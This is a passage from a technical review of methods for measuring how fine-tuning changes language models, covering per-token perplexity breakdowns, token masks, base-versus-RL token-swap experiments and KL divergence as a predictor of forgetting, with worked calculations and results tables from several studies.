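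These results also complicate the medical example, because a model that gives medical text in general a higher probability will give "patients" a higher probability too, even if it has learned nothing new about patients. Researchers can reduce this effect by scoring domain words only once the subject of the passage is clear.

### Reporting results by kind of token

The simplest remedy is to report separate figures for different kinds of token alongside the overall average. *TiC-LM* (2025), a benchmark for models trained on web pages from successive periods, reports perplexity on all tokens for some tests and on only proper nouns or correct answers for others. A language-processing program finds the proper nouns automatically. Magnusson and colleagues go further and recommend reporting the average loss for individual vocabulary entries.

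Studies should also state how they average. *TiC-LM* pools all proper nouns, so pages with many names count for more. Prasad and colleagues, who compared KL on true and false claims, averaged within each answer and then across answers, so long and short answers count equally. The two methods can give different results if the amount of change varies with length.

Breaking down the average also leaves fewer tokens for each figure. Magnusson and colleagues aim for at least 100,000 tokens per domain. If 10% of 100,000 tokens are domain words, their figure is computed from 10,000 tokens, and the effective sample size is smaller when many of those tokens come from the same documents.

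KL requires particular care, because it covers every token that might come next, including those that did not. Suppose that the base model gives a line break a probability of 0.3 at some position and all other tokens a combined 0.7. Fine-tuning cuts the line break to 0.05 and raises all the others in proportion, to a combined 0.95. The forward KL is

0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.95) = 0.324 nats

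If the next token in the text is a domain word, a breakdown by next token counts all 0.324 nats as change at a domain word, even though the relative probabilities of the words have not changed. The surprisal of that word also falls by ln(0.95/0.7) = 0.305 nats, about the same as the gain in the medical example, but only because the model now assigns less probability to line breaks.

The formula for splitting KL into a head and a tail can separate the two effects. With line breaks in one group and all other tokens in the other, the KL between the group totals is 0.324 nats and the KL within each group is zero. For perplexity, the apparent gain disappears if one rescales the probabilities of the tokens other than line breaks to add up to 1 before computing a domain word's surprisal. Both calculations require the probability of a line break at positions where none occurs, so they are impossible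 if the software saved only the chosen token's probability.

### Tests built from domain keywords

Another approach is to test only words closely tied to the subject. Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, describe a method that builds such tests automatically from a collection of papers:

1. Extract about 300 key phrases, such as "reinforcement learning", from the abstracts.
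2. Find sentences in the full papers that are close in meaning to each phrase.
3. List the words that occur most often in those sentences, leaving out function words and any word that appears with more than 80% of the key phrases.
4. Cut each sentence off just before one of the listed words, and record where the model ranks that word among all possible next tokens.

One test sentence describes learning by gradient descent and stops before "backpropagation". A variant of the method favours rarer terms. In both versions, the final score is the average rank after discarding the highest and lowest 20% of values. Using ranks limits the effect of layout, because making a line break less likely can move another token up by at most one place.

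To check the method in the domain of artificial intelligence, Sharma and colleagues wrote 281 test items by hand from a textbook. Across six models, the automated scores correlated at 0.99 with scores on this handmade test. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests, which correlated at 0.91 with the handmade one, and used these as the reference in their other experiments.

They then trained Llama-2-7B further on subjects at varying distances from artificial intelligence, including computational linguistics and materials science. Scores from the two versions of the method correlated with the Claude test at 0.97 and 0.89, while perplexity correlated with it less strongly. In another experiment, they trained the model on 12 domains in succession, and perplexity showed no clear relation to the reference scores.

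Perplexity did better in other experiments. It correlated well with the Claude test across base models from different families, but not across their chat versions. When the researchers trained GPT-2 XL on various sequences of subjects, perplexity followed roughly the same trend as the other scores, with odd results in two cases. Keyword tests had the clearest advantage over perplexity when comparing versions of Llama-2-7B, which is closer to comparing a fine-tuned model with its base.

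The experiments do not show how much of that advantage comes from ignoring uninformative tokens. Sharma and colleagues measured perplexity on papers from M2D2 but built their tests from another collection, and they scored the tests by rank, whereas perplexity is based on probability. A fairer comparison would use the same sentences for both and compute perplexity once over all tokens and once over the target words.

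The reference also depends partly on the automated method, because Claude wrote the reference questions from key phrases that the method had selected. With only six models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.91 runs from about 0.4 to 0.99. A high score shows only that a model can complete typical sentences in a field. The model may have learned that "replay" often follows "experience" without being able to explain what experience replay is.

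### Choosing which tokens to leave out

A token mask is a rule for excluding some tokens from an average. In domain comparisons, a mask that drops all line breaks, punctuation and function words can remove tokens that matter, because the same token can be trivial in one context and decisive in another. "Not" is a function word, yet it reverses the meaning of "This drug is not safe in pregnancy". Line breaks are part of the grammar in some programming languages. *Sparse but Critical* found that "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, even though divergence was low at the great majority of its occurrences.

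LongPPL, a version of perplexity for long documents, chooses tokens by context instead of by identity, so the same word can count in one place and not in another. According to *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), a separate reference model predicts each token twice, once with the whole preceding text and once with only a nearby part. LongPPL keeps a token if the longer context clearly improved the prediction and the token was not hard to predict with that context.

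*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that LongPPL correlates well with performance on long-document tasks, whereas several studies found that ordinary perplexity did not. But the survey also describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned one base model, LLaMA2-7B, with several methods for handling longer texts, and the ordinary perplexities of the resulting models correlated significantly with their task performance.

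A mask that improves results on one task can worsen them on another. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested LongPPL on different ways of writing out the reasoning behind an answer. With Gemma-3 4B, two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. The texts were short, so LongPPL's correction for long contexts made little difference. Masks can also leave too few tokens for a reliable score. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* skips documents with fewer than 10 selected tokens because their scores are sometimes extremely large.

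Tokens can be weighted instead of being either kept or dropped entirely. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) gives more weight during training to words that are frequent in one document but rare in others. Ordinary perplexity stayed about the same or improved in five of six set-ups and worsened from 17.23 to 18.36 in the other. These results concern training, so they do not show that a weighted perplexity would better measure what a model has learned.

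Researchers can also bias the result by choosing which tokens to count after seeing the data. Suppose fine-tuning has had no real effect on 50 equally common kinds of token, but sampling noise gives each kind's measured change in surprisal a standard error of 0.05 nats. About half the kinds will appear to fall in surprisal, by 0.04 nats on average. A researcher who excluded the other half as uninformative would report a 4% fall in perplexity that came entirely from noise.

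*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* limits its comparison to ten tokens, selected using the fine-tuned model's scores. The training under study therefore affects which tokens are compared. Tokens that training made more likely tend to stay in the comparison, and those it made much less likely tend to drop out.

Researchers can avoid most of this bias by choosing the mask before the comparison, using separate documents and a model other than the fine-tuned one. They should report the results with and without the mask, the share of tokens it removes, and any change in the conclusion under a slightly different mask.

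*Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026), a study of training language models further on Nepali, fixed its scoring method in advance. For the Llama models, each test passage was to begin with a standard start token, but it emerged after the results were in that the further training had not included this token. The difference between two ways of adding Nepali vocabulary was 0.0058 bits per byte with the start token and 0.027, more than four times as large, with the separator that the models had seen in training. The study reports the first figure as the planned result and labels the second a later check.

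## Experiments that swap tokens between the two models

Breaking down an average by kind of token shows where two models differ, but even a large difference may not affect whether an answer is right. To test whether it does, researchers can have one model write most of each answer and the other choose the tokens at a few selected positions, then check whether those tokens change the accuracy of the final answers.

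*Sparse but Critical*, a paper by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, reports many such experiments. The base model was Qwen2.5-32B, and its two fine-tuned versions were trained with RL on problems whose answers software can check. One version, SimpleRL, used GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question and makes the better ones more probable. The other used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the penalty for drifting from the base model and lets a single update raise a token's probability by more.

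### Where RL changed the predictions

The team sampled 32 answers to each problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. They ran both the base model and the RL model on the RL model's answers and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at every position. Divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Yet accuracy on the 2024 problems was 8% for the base model, 26% for SimpleRL and 45% for DAPO.

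The exact shares depend on truncation. The team used top-p truncation at 0.7, so the divergence covers only the tokens kept. If there are two possible tokens and RL raises the first one's probability from 0.72 to 0.99, both models keep only that token and the divergence is zero, whereas the full distributions give 0.09 nats. Truncation can also inflate the divergence. A rise from 0.69 to 0.71 removes the second token from the RL model's set and gives 0.12 nats, compared with 0.0002 for the full distributions. The sparse pattern also holds without truncation, but the figures of 83% and 98% are not comparable with untruncated results.

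Average divergence was highest near the start of an answer, fell in the middle and rose slightly towards the end. The team links the early peak to choosing an approach and the late rise to formatting the final answer. Individual answers followed this pattern less closely, with large divergences scattered throughout.

Where divergence between the RL and base models was low, the base model usually had low entropy, meaning that it gave most of the probability to very few tokens. SimpleRL's large changes came mostly where the base model had high entropy, while DAPO also changed many low-entropy predictions. At high-divergence positions, the RL model's most probable token was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's most probable tokens at those positions had a base-model probability below 1%.

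The word "the" appears often at high-divergence positions because it is common, even though most of its occurrences barely shift. If "the" makes up 4% of a 100,000-token sample and shifts strongly at 2% of its occurrences, it accounts for 80 high-divergence positions. A rarer word that occurs 50 times and shifts strongly every time accounts for only 50. A list of the most frequent shifted tokens should therefore also give the share of each token's occurrences that shifted.

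For comparison, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B by SFT on 42,000 examples from a dataset of solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. SFT produced large divergences at many more positions than RL did. Divergence was again highest near the start of the answer, but it stayed elevated throughout. The SFT model also preferred tokens outside the base model's top three more often. This agrees with the token-rank studies, in which RL changed the top-ranked token at far fewer positions than SFT. However, as in those studies, the two models also differed in their training data and in the answers used for scoring, so SFT itself may not explain the whole difference.

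### How the swapping works

To insert the RL model's tokens into the base model's answers, the software repeats four steps:

1. Both models read the question and the answer so far.
2. The software computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their next-token distributions.
3. If the divergence is above a set threshold, the RL model chooses the next token. Otherwise, the base model does.
4. The software adds the chosen token to the answer, and both models continue from it until the answer ends or reaches the length limit.

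In one experiment, the base model writes most of the answer and the RL model chooses the tokens at a few high-divergence positions. This tests whether those choices are enough to improve the base model's answers. The reverse experiment lets the RL model write most of the answer and the base model choose at high-divergence positions, to test whether the RL model's accuracy depends on its choices there. For Qwen2.5-32B, the divergence thresholds ranged from 0.03 to 0.1 nats.

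The team also varied the limit on the number of swaps so they could plot accuracy against it. After reaching the limit, the main model finished the answer alone.

Many swaps have no effect because both models pick the same token. On the 2024 problems, SimpleRL chose 7.6% of the tokens in the base model's answers, but only 3.9% of tokens changed as a result. The table counts only the changed tokens:

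| Problems | Main model | Swapped-in tokens | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| 2024 | Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| 2024 | DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| 2025 | Base | SimpleRL | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
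| 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| 2025 | Base | DAPO | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | over 33% |
| 2025 | DAPO | Base | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, and even the first few made a measurable difference. The gain therefore did not depend on one decisive token or on making every swap. Another model, Mistral-Small-24B, showed the same pattern in both directions.

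On the 2025 problems, the base model with SimpleRL's tokens scored just over 14%, slightly better than SimpleRL's own 12.7%. The team suggests that the mixture may avoid some of SimpleRL's errors. But the gap is only about a dozen of the 960 answers, so it could easily be chance.

### Why swapping supports a causal claim

A correlation between mean divergence and accuracy across models doesn't show that the divergent tokens affect the answers, because training may have caused both. A swap experiment keeps both models' weights fixed and changes only which model chooses the token at certain positions. Any difference in accuracy beyond sampling noise must come from those choices and their effects on the rest of the answer. In the terms of *Sparse but Critical*, inserting the RL model's choices into the base model's answers tests whether those choices are sufficient for the accuracy gain, and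 inserting the base model's choices into the RL model's answers tests whether the RL model's choices are necessary.

The evidence that the RL model's tokens are necessary for its accuracy gain is weaker, because inserting the base model's tokens also interrupts the RL model's reasoning with text it might not have written. That interruption could do harm whatever the tokens are. On the 2025 problems, SimpleRL's accuracy with the inserted tokens even fell slightly below the base model's. Swapping in equally plausible tokens from a third model would show how much of the loss comes from the interruption.

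As a control for the forward direction, the team replaced tokens at random positions in the base model's answers with DAPO's tokens. Accuracy rose much more slowly than with swaps at high-divergence positions. This was expected because the two models agree at most positions, so a random swap usually changes nothing. The control confirms that the position of a swap matters, but it does not separate the effect of the position from that of the token chosen there.

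There is also a mathematical reason to expect the forward swaps to work. If the RL model chooses the token wherever the two models differ much, the resulting text is close to what the RL model could have written alone. For a version that uses a KL threshold, the team proves that the whole-text KL between the mixture and the RL model cannot exceed the threshold times the average number of positions without a swap. With a threshold of 0.03 nats and an average of 1,000 such positions, the limit is 30 nats, which is too loose to guarantee similar accuracy. The actual divergence may be far smaller, because the KL at most positions is well below the threshold.

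In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had both models always choose their most likely token, and replaced the base model's token with the RL model's wherever the two differed. This must produce exactly the text that the RL model would have written, so the accuracies had to match. More usefully, they found that across four pairs of base and RL models, the most likely tokens differed at only about 1–4% of positions in the base model's answers to MATH-500.

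### Separating the position from the token

Akgül and colleagues also kept the positions fixed and replaced the RL model's token with a random one from the base model's top 20. Accuracy was no better than the base model's and often worse. But a random choice from 20 candidates will often be poor, so a fairer control would insert a sensible token.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, included such a control. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RL and tested it on 120 AIME problems, with 16 answers to each. In their swapping method, the RL model's most likely token replaced the base model's wherever the first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Elsewhere, the base model sampled as usual. The RL model's answers nearly always began with "Alright", so the researchers also tested that word alone:

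| How the answer was written | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| As above, with the base model's own first choice wherever the models disagreed | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the RL model's first choice wherever they disagreed | 18.4% |
| RL model alone | 19.3% |

The swaps recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%. Swapping only the opening word recovered about a third. The third row shows the result of a test of whether the base model only needed to stop sampling at random at difficult points. That change added only 1.5 percentage points, while repeated runs of the base model varied by about two points. Using the RL model's tokens at such positions added another 3.7 points, so much of the benefit came from the tokens themselves.

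Few of those tokens look important. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three quarters of the changed tokens were ordinary rewordings, and only about 2% were opening or pause words such as "Wait". Across all the answers, the RL model inserted "the" more often than any other token. When the researchers made the base model write "Wait" according to a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5%. Depending on where it appears, the word can introduce a useful check or interrupt sound reasoning.

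Swapping a token also affects the text generated after it. The answers with swaps averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248 and close to the RL model's 6,504. The base model still chose 96% of the tokens, but the swaps changed the text it was continuing, so those tokens can't be assumed to match the ones it would have written without swaps.

### Large divergences can be unimportant

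A token's probability can shift a lot for reasons unrelated to the answer. In *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, He, Wu and Wang (2026) took 400 answers to mathematics problems and had the model that wrote them score every token again under two prompts, one calling the solution brilliant and correct and the other calling it terrible and wrong. Large shifts were common at replaceable words such as "The", "But" and "So", while digits and operators mostly kept their probabilities. Over 90% of the tokens that shifted noticeably under both prompts shifted in the same direction, although the prompts had opposite meanings.

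This experiment shows that a large shift at "But" can reflect the model's sensitivity to context at that token and have little to do with whether the solution is correct. The experiment changed the prompt and not the model's weights, so it does not show which shifts matter after fine-tuning.

The Qwen team used divergence to guide the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving extra weight either to tokens whose predictions were changing most between updates or to those changing least. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 45.1% when the most changeable tokens got extra weight, 44.9% when the least changeable did, and 42.5% with ordinary DAPO. The two opposite weightings did almost equally well, so the results give no reason to think that high-divergence tokens are the best to train on.

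### How far the results extend

The Qwen team's figures for sparsity, position and entropy come from text written by the RL models, so they don't measure how the models differ on text the base model would usually write. In their first-choice comparison, Akgül and colleagues used the base models' answers and also found few disagreements, which partly fills this gap.

In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) also worked with a base model's answers, comparing Qwen3-0.6B-Base with Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model more than ten times its size. The largest disagreements clustered near the start of the answers. Letting the larger model choose about 4% of tokens, at positions of high disagreement, raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 13.0% to 29.1%. Letting it choose 25% of tokens gave 26.4% when the positions were random and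 25.7% when they were all at the beginning, so an early position was not enough by itself. However, the larger model is not a fine-tuned version of the smaller one, so its tokens may also supply knowledge that the smaller model never had.

Shen and colleagues also tested a closer pair, Llama-3.1-8B and a version that DeepSeek had trained with SFT on its reasoning model's answers. The swaps recovered about 91% of the gain in the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, but they replaced about 20% of the tokens. That fits the finding that SFT changes predictions at more positions than RL does. But the selection rule and the measure of success differed from those in the RL experiments, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

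The swap experiments tested only Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, mostly on mathematics problems with a single checkable answer. The Qwen team found similarly sparse changes on graduate-level science questions but did not report swaps on them. An essay or a conversation can be good in many ways, so its quality may depend less on a few early choices.

### Reporting more than the mean

A change that greatly affects accuracy can barely affect mean divergence. For SimpleRL, accuracy on the 2024 problems tripled, although more than 98% of positions had near-zero divergence. Even if all the other positions had the maximum Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.69 nats, they would add less than 0.014 nats to the mean.

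The word "Alright" is a more extreme case. That one word recovered about a third of the gain in accuracy. If the base model gives it a probability of 1% at the start of an answer and the RL model gives it nearly 100%, the reverse KL at that position is about 4.6 nats, but this adds only 0.0007 nats to the average over an answer of 6,504 tokens.

Studies should therefore report the upper tail of the divergence along with the mean. For SimpleRL, even the 95th percentile is close to zero, so the 99th percentile or higher is needed. Studies should also report the share of positions above a stated threshold and how much of the total divergence those positions contribute. It is useful to report the number and size of large changes separately because one can rise while the other falls. When the Qwen team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a stricter limit on increases in token probabilities, fewer positions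 changed, but the largest changes were bigger.

Many plots divide each answer into equal fractions of its length, which can hide a change at the beginning. The first 1% of a 6,500-token answer contains 65 tokens, so averaging over them would dilute the effect of "Alright". Reporting the first few tokens individually avoids this. The end of the answer also needs its own figure because changes there may affect only formatting.

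There is some evidence that the upper tail helps identify wrong answers. Shen and colleagues averaged the 100 largest disagreements in each of the small model's answers and measured how well this score separated wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.77 on MATH-500 and 0.85 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The small model's own uncertainty did almost as well, with 0.72 and 0.82. Length may explain part of both results, because a longer answer has more chances to contain large values and the small model sometimes failed by repeating itself indefinitely.

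Researchers can use the upper tail to choose which positions to test, but only swaps can show whether the token choices at those positions affect the result. Swap tests take a lot of compute because both models must run at every step. Zhang and colleagues needed more than seven GPU-hours to produce 16 answers to each of 30 problems.

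## Divergence as evidence of stability

Two models that make identical predictions after every prefix will behave identically. A small KL from the base model is weaker evidence that a fine-tuned model has kept its earlier abilities and behaviour, because a measured KL is an average over a sample of prefixes, and a few changed tokens can be enough to triple a model's accuracy. Researchers have tested whether a small KL indicates stability mostly by studying forgetting, the loss of performance on earlier tasks after training on a new one.

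### KL on the new task as a predictor of forgetting

The main evidence in favour comes from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal's *RL's Razor* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one new task at a time (mathematics, chemistry questions or calling software tools) and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Some runs used SFT, and others used RL with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for drifting from the base model. Because results depend on settings such as the learning rate, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming. As the RL models improved at the new task, their scores on these benchmarks hardly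 changed. SFT models that did equally well on the new task had lost much more of their earlier performance.

Finding out what determines the loss required hundreds of training runs, which would have taken too much compute with language models, so the researchers used a small image classifier. It first learned to recognise items of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. In the digit task, any answer with the same parity as the digit pictured counted as correct, so the classifier could label a 4 as an 8. The task therefore had many correct solutions, much as a question to a language model has many acceptable answers.

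Shenfeld and colleagues trained the model further on only the digits and measured forgetting as the drop in its accuracy on clothing. One SFT version labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another chose labels at random, from 0 and 4 for even digits and from 1 and 5 for odd ones. RL rewarded any answer with the correct parity. They collected about 500 results per method, including training checkpoints, and plotted forgetting against the forward KL from the base model on the digit task. A single curve fit the results from all the methods and explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96).

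For the language models, the fit between KL and forgetting had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy, though other influences on forgetting would produce scatter too. The fit also pools SFT and RL models. Since the RL models had both low KL and little forgetting, the gap between the two groups may account for part of the R², and KL may be worse at ranking models trained with the same method.

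### The oracle experiment and the rival predictors

A correlation between KL and forgetting could arise simply because heavier training increases both. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues kept using SFT but changed the labels. For each image, they calculated the label probabilities that were always correct but otherwise as close as possible to the base model's predictions. These "oracle" labels keep the base model's relative probabilities for the correct digits and set the others to zero. Suppose the base model sees a picture of a 4 and gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.12 and each odd digit 0.08. The oracle gives each even digit 0.2, so its reverse KL from the base model is ln(1/0.6) = 0.51 nats. Always labelling the picture 0 gives ln(1/0.12) = 2.12 nats.

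SFT on the oracle labels caused less forgetting than RL did. SFT on labels from an RL-trained model gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as RL. So in this task, what the model learned to predict mattered more than whether it was trained with SFT or RL. However, the oracle labels are also more varied than the arbitrary ones, so KL was not the only thing that differed.

The researchers also tried other measures of change on the image task:

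| Measure of change | R² with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between predictions | 0.56 |
| Change in weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

KL in either direction, and to a lesser extent total variation, predicted forgetting clearly better than changes in weights or activations did, but Euclidean distance between predictions did not. The researchers single out forward KL, but reverse KL did almost as well, so the table gives little reason to prefer one direction. Their explanation of why RL stays close to the base model also concerns reverse KL, not forward KL. Sampling answers from a model and keeping only the correct ones produces the distribution with the lowest reverse KL from that model among all distributions that are always correct.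 Under simplifying assumptions that real networks do not fully meet, repeated RL updates lead to the nearest model that always succeeds.

Shenfeld and colleagues also rejected the idea that RL forgets less because it changes fewer weights. In their runs, many weights stayed the same only because the 16-bit format rounded small updates away. Training in 32 bits changed those weights too, and performance was the same.

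### Weaker results from Retaining by Doing

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but KL was a much poorer predictor of forgetting in their models. They started from instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models and trained them on one of three tasks: instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval), multiple-choice questions on general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, a puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target. For SFT, a larger Llama model generated the answers. For "Self-SFT", the base model generated them and the researchers kept the correct ones.

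The table gives the forward KL, estimated from 100 examples, and the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points. These tasks included mathematics and safety tests.

| Training | Llama 1B: KL | Llama 1B: drop | Qwen 1.5B: KL | Qwen 1.5B: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Self-SFT | 52.4 | 6.9 | 25.0 | 3.0 |
| IFEval, SFT | 61.1 | 26.2 | 47.8 | 6.2 |
| IFEval, RL | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
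| MMLU, Self-SFT | 39.3 | 34.6 | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| MMLU, SFT | 48.4 | 28.9 | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| MMLU, RL | 4.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Countdown, Self-SFT | 796.7 | 25.3 | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Countdown, SFT | 1,254.7 | 24.2 | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| Countdown, RL | 70.6 | −0.6 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

For each model and task, RL gave the smallest KL and the smallest drop. Over all 18 results, however, the correlation between KL and the drop was only 0.52. In four of the six comparisons between SFT and Self-SFT, the version with the larger KL forgot less.

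### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies measured forward KL on the task the model had just learned, so the direction of KL cannot explain their disagreement. Their headline figures are not directly comparable, because a correlation of 0.52 corresponds to an R² of 0.27 for a straight line, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve. Even if the 18 results were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.07 to 0.79.

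Pooling the three tasks probably matters more. A mean of over 1,000 nats per token is implausible, so the KL values must be totals over whole answers, and the Countdown values are far larger than the rest. Within each training task, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. These figures are rough because each is based on six models and depends heavily on the difference between RL and the two kinds of SFT. They still suggest that KL is a better guide among models trained on the same task than across tasks.

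Learning a task requires some change, and the amount depends on the starting point. Raising a model's success rate from 10% to 90% requires a reverse KL of at least 1.76 nats per answer, compared with at least 0.37 nats when the model starts at 50%. A model may therefore have a higher KL because it had more to learn, without any extra damage to its other abilities.

Noise could account for the four reversals, so none of them is strong evidence that a larger KL can go with less forgetting. If the standard deviation of KL across answers is about equal to its mean, 100 examples give a standard error of about 10% of the mean. The gaps between 846.6 and 896.1 for Qwen on Countdown and between 39.3 and 48.4 for Llama on MMLU could then easily be chance. In the other two reversals the KL values clearly differ, but the drops are only 1.1 and 2.1 points apart.

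In these experiments, KL on the new task separates RL from SFT well, but it doesn't precisely predict the amount of forgetting. After training on IFEval, Llama's KL was 52.4 with Self-SFT and 61.1 with SFT, about one standard error apart, yet the drops from forgetting were 6.9 and 26.2 points. If both KL estimates were exact, a 17% larger KL would have come with nearly four times as much forgetting.

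Self-SFT also complicates the oracle result, because it shows that choosing training answers close to the base model does not guarantee a low final KL. The base model's own correct answers are samples from the always-correct distribution nearest to the base model, so they are the language-model counterpart of the oracle labels. Self-SFT still produced large KLs and heavy forgetting. One likely reason is that two passes over a fixed set of answers teach a model those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from. When Chen and colleagues had the current model write new answers before each pass, it forgot little or nothing.

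Chen and colleagues ran RL with and without an explicit KL penalty. The balance between learning and forgetting was similar in both cases, except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

### Two ways to lose a behaviour

A model can lose a behaviour by producing it less often or by producing it less well. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, call these mass forgetting and old-component drift, and study them in a simple mathematical model. The output comes from an old behaviour with probability β and from a new one with probability 1 − β. If the two never produce the same output, SFT on new examples alone minimises

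ln( 1/(1 − β) ) + error in the new behaviour

The first term is smallest when β is zero, so training eliminates the old behaviour even if the model could still produce it perfectly. Mixing old examples into the data prevents this, and the old behaviour's final share equals the share of old examples. RL preserves the old behaviour in this analysis, but only because its target explicitly includes that behaviour. The proof does not cover RL with an arbitrary reward.

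The same set-up shows how a mean KL can miss mass forgetting. Suppose the base model answers a prompt in the old way half the time, and fine-tuning cuts this to 1% without changing either kind of answer. The forward KL over whole answers is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) = 1.61 nats

If the first token determines which kind of answer follows, all 1.61 nats of the forward KL come from that position. The mean over a 500-token answer is then 0.003 nats, although the old behaviour has nearly disappeared. The reverse KL is only 0.64 nats, so the forward KL is again better for detecting what a model has lost.

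### Self-distillation and successive tasks

If RL causes less forgetting because it trains the model on its own answers, other methods that do so might be equally stable. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). In SDPO, a copy of the model receives extra information, such as a correct solution, and the model learns to match the copy's predictions at every token of its own answers.

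A model was trained on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. With SDPO and a fixed copy of the model, accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.7% to 56.4% after the first stage but fell back to 34.4% by the end. Accuracy in tool use ended at 9.9%, compared with 48.9% for the base model. With a copy that changed quickly along with the model, performance fell to near zero after the third stage. The model trained with GRPO improved more slowly but finished above the base model in every category.

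Wang and colleagues offer a partial explanation in terms of KL. For any success rate, some distribution over answers achieves it with the lowest possible reverse KL from the base model. They prove that a model that perfectly matched its informed copy would usually be further from the base model than this minimum, because the copy also favours a particular line of reasoning or style of formatting. They rely on the relation that Shenfeld and colleagues found to link this extra KL to extra forgetting, so the theorem is not a separate test of that relation. They measured drift in the weights and in numerical representations of the answers, and both drifted more with SDPO than with GRPO.

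A large change sometimes helped. After SDPO training on science, accuracy on AIME mathematics problems rose from 32.7% to 55.6%. The biggest losses tended to be on tasks at an intermediate distance from the training data. Wang and colleagues suggest that these tasks were close enough for training to affect but too different to benefit. For example, training on mathematics with SDPO cut accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 62.9% to 58.7%. KL measured only on the new task, or only on very different text, could miss this middle range.

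### Which text to measure drift on

Measuring KL on old tasks seems more direct than measuring it on the new one, but Shenfeld and colleagues chose the new task partly because nobody can list everything a language model could do before fine-tuning. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) measured KL on a selection of old tasks. They taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions with SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with RL. The model after RL had a larger KL from the base model than the model after SFT, but it performed better on the old tasks, so in this case a larger KL accompanied less forgetting.

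They also compared circuits, the groups of internal components that a model relies on for a task, but considered only attention heads, which pass information between positions in a text. The model after RL kept about 68% of the heads in the base model's circuit, and the model after SFT kept 52%. They identified the circuits with chemistry questions, so the percentages do not directly show what happened to the mechanisms behind the old abilities. The study also covers only one model and one new task, and it reports which KL was larger without giving the values. Even so, it gives a reason not to treat every change on an old task as damage. RL may have altered wording or confidence without harming the answers, or repaired some of what SFT had disrupted.

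Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, studied the choice of text by adding penalties during training. They used RL to train Qwen3-VL models, which accept images and text, on one subject at a time, then tested them on ten other benchmarks. In the worst case, object-counting accuracy fell by 67% relative to the base model. The average over all the benchmarks hardly changed, because other scores rose in the same runs.

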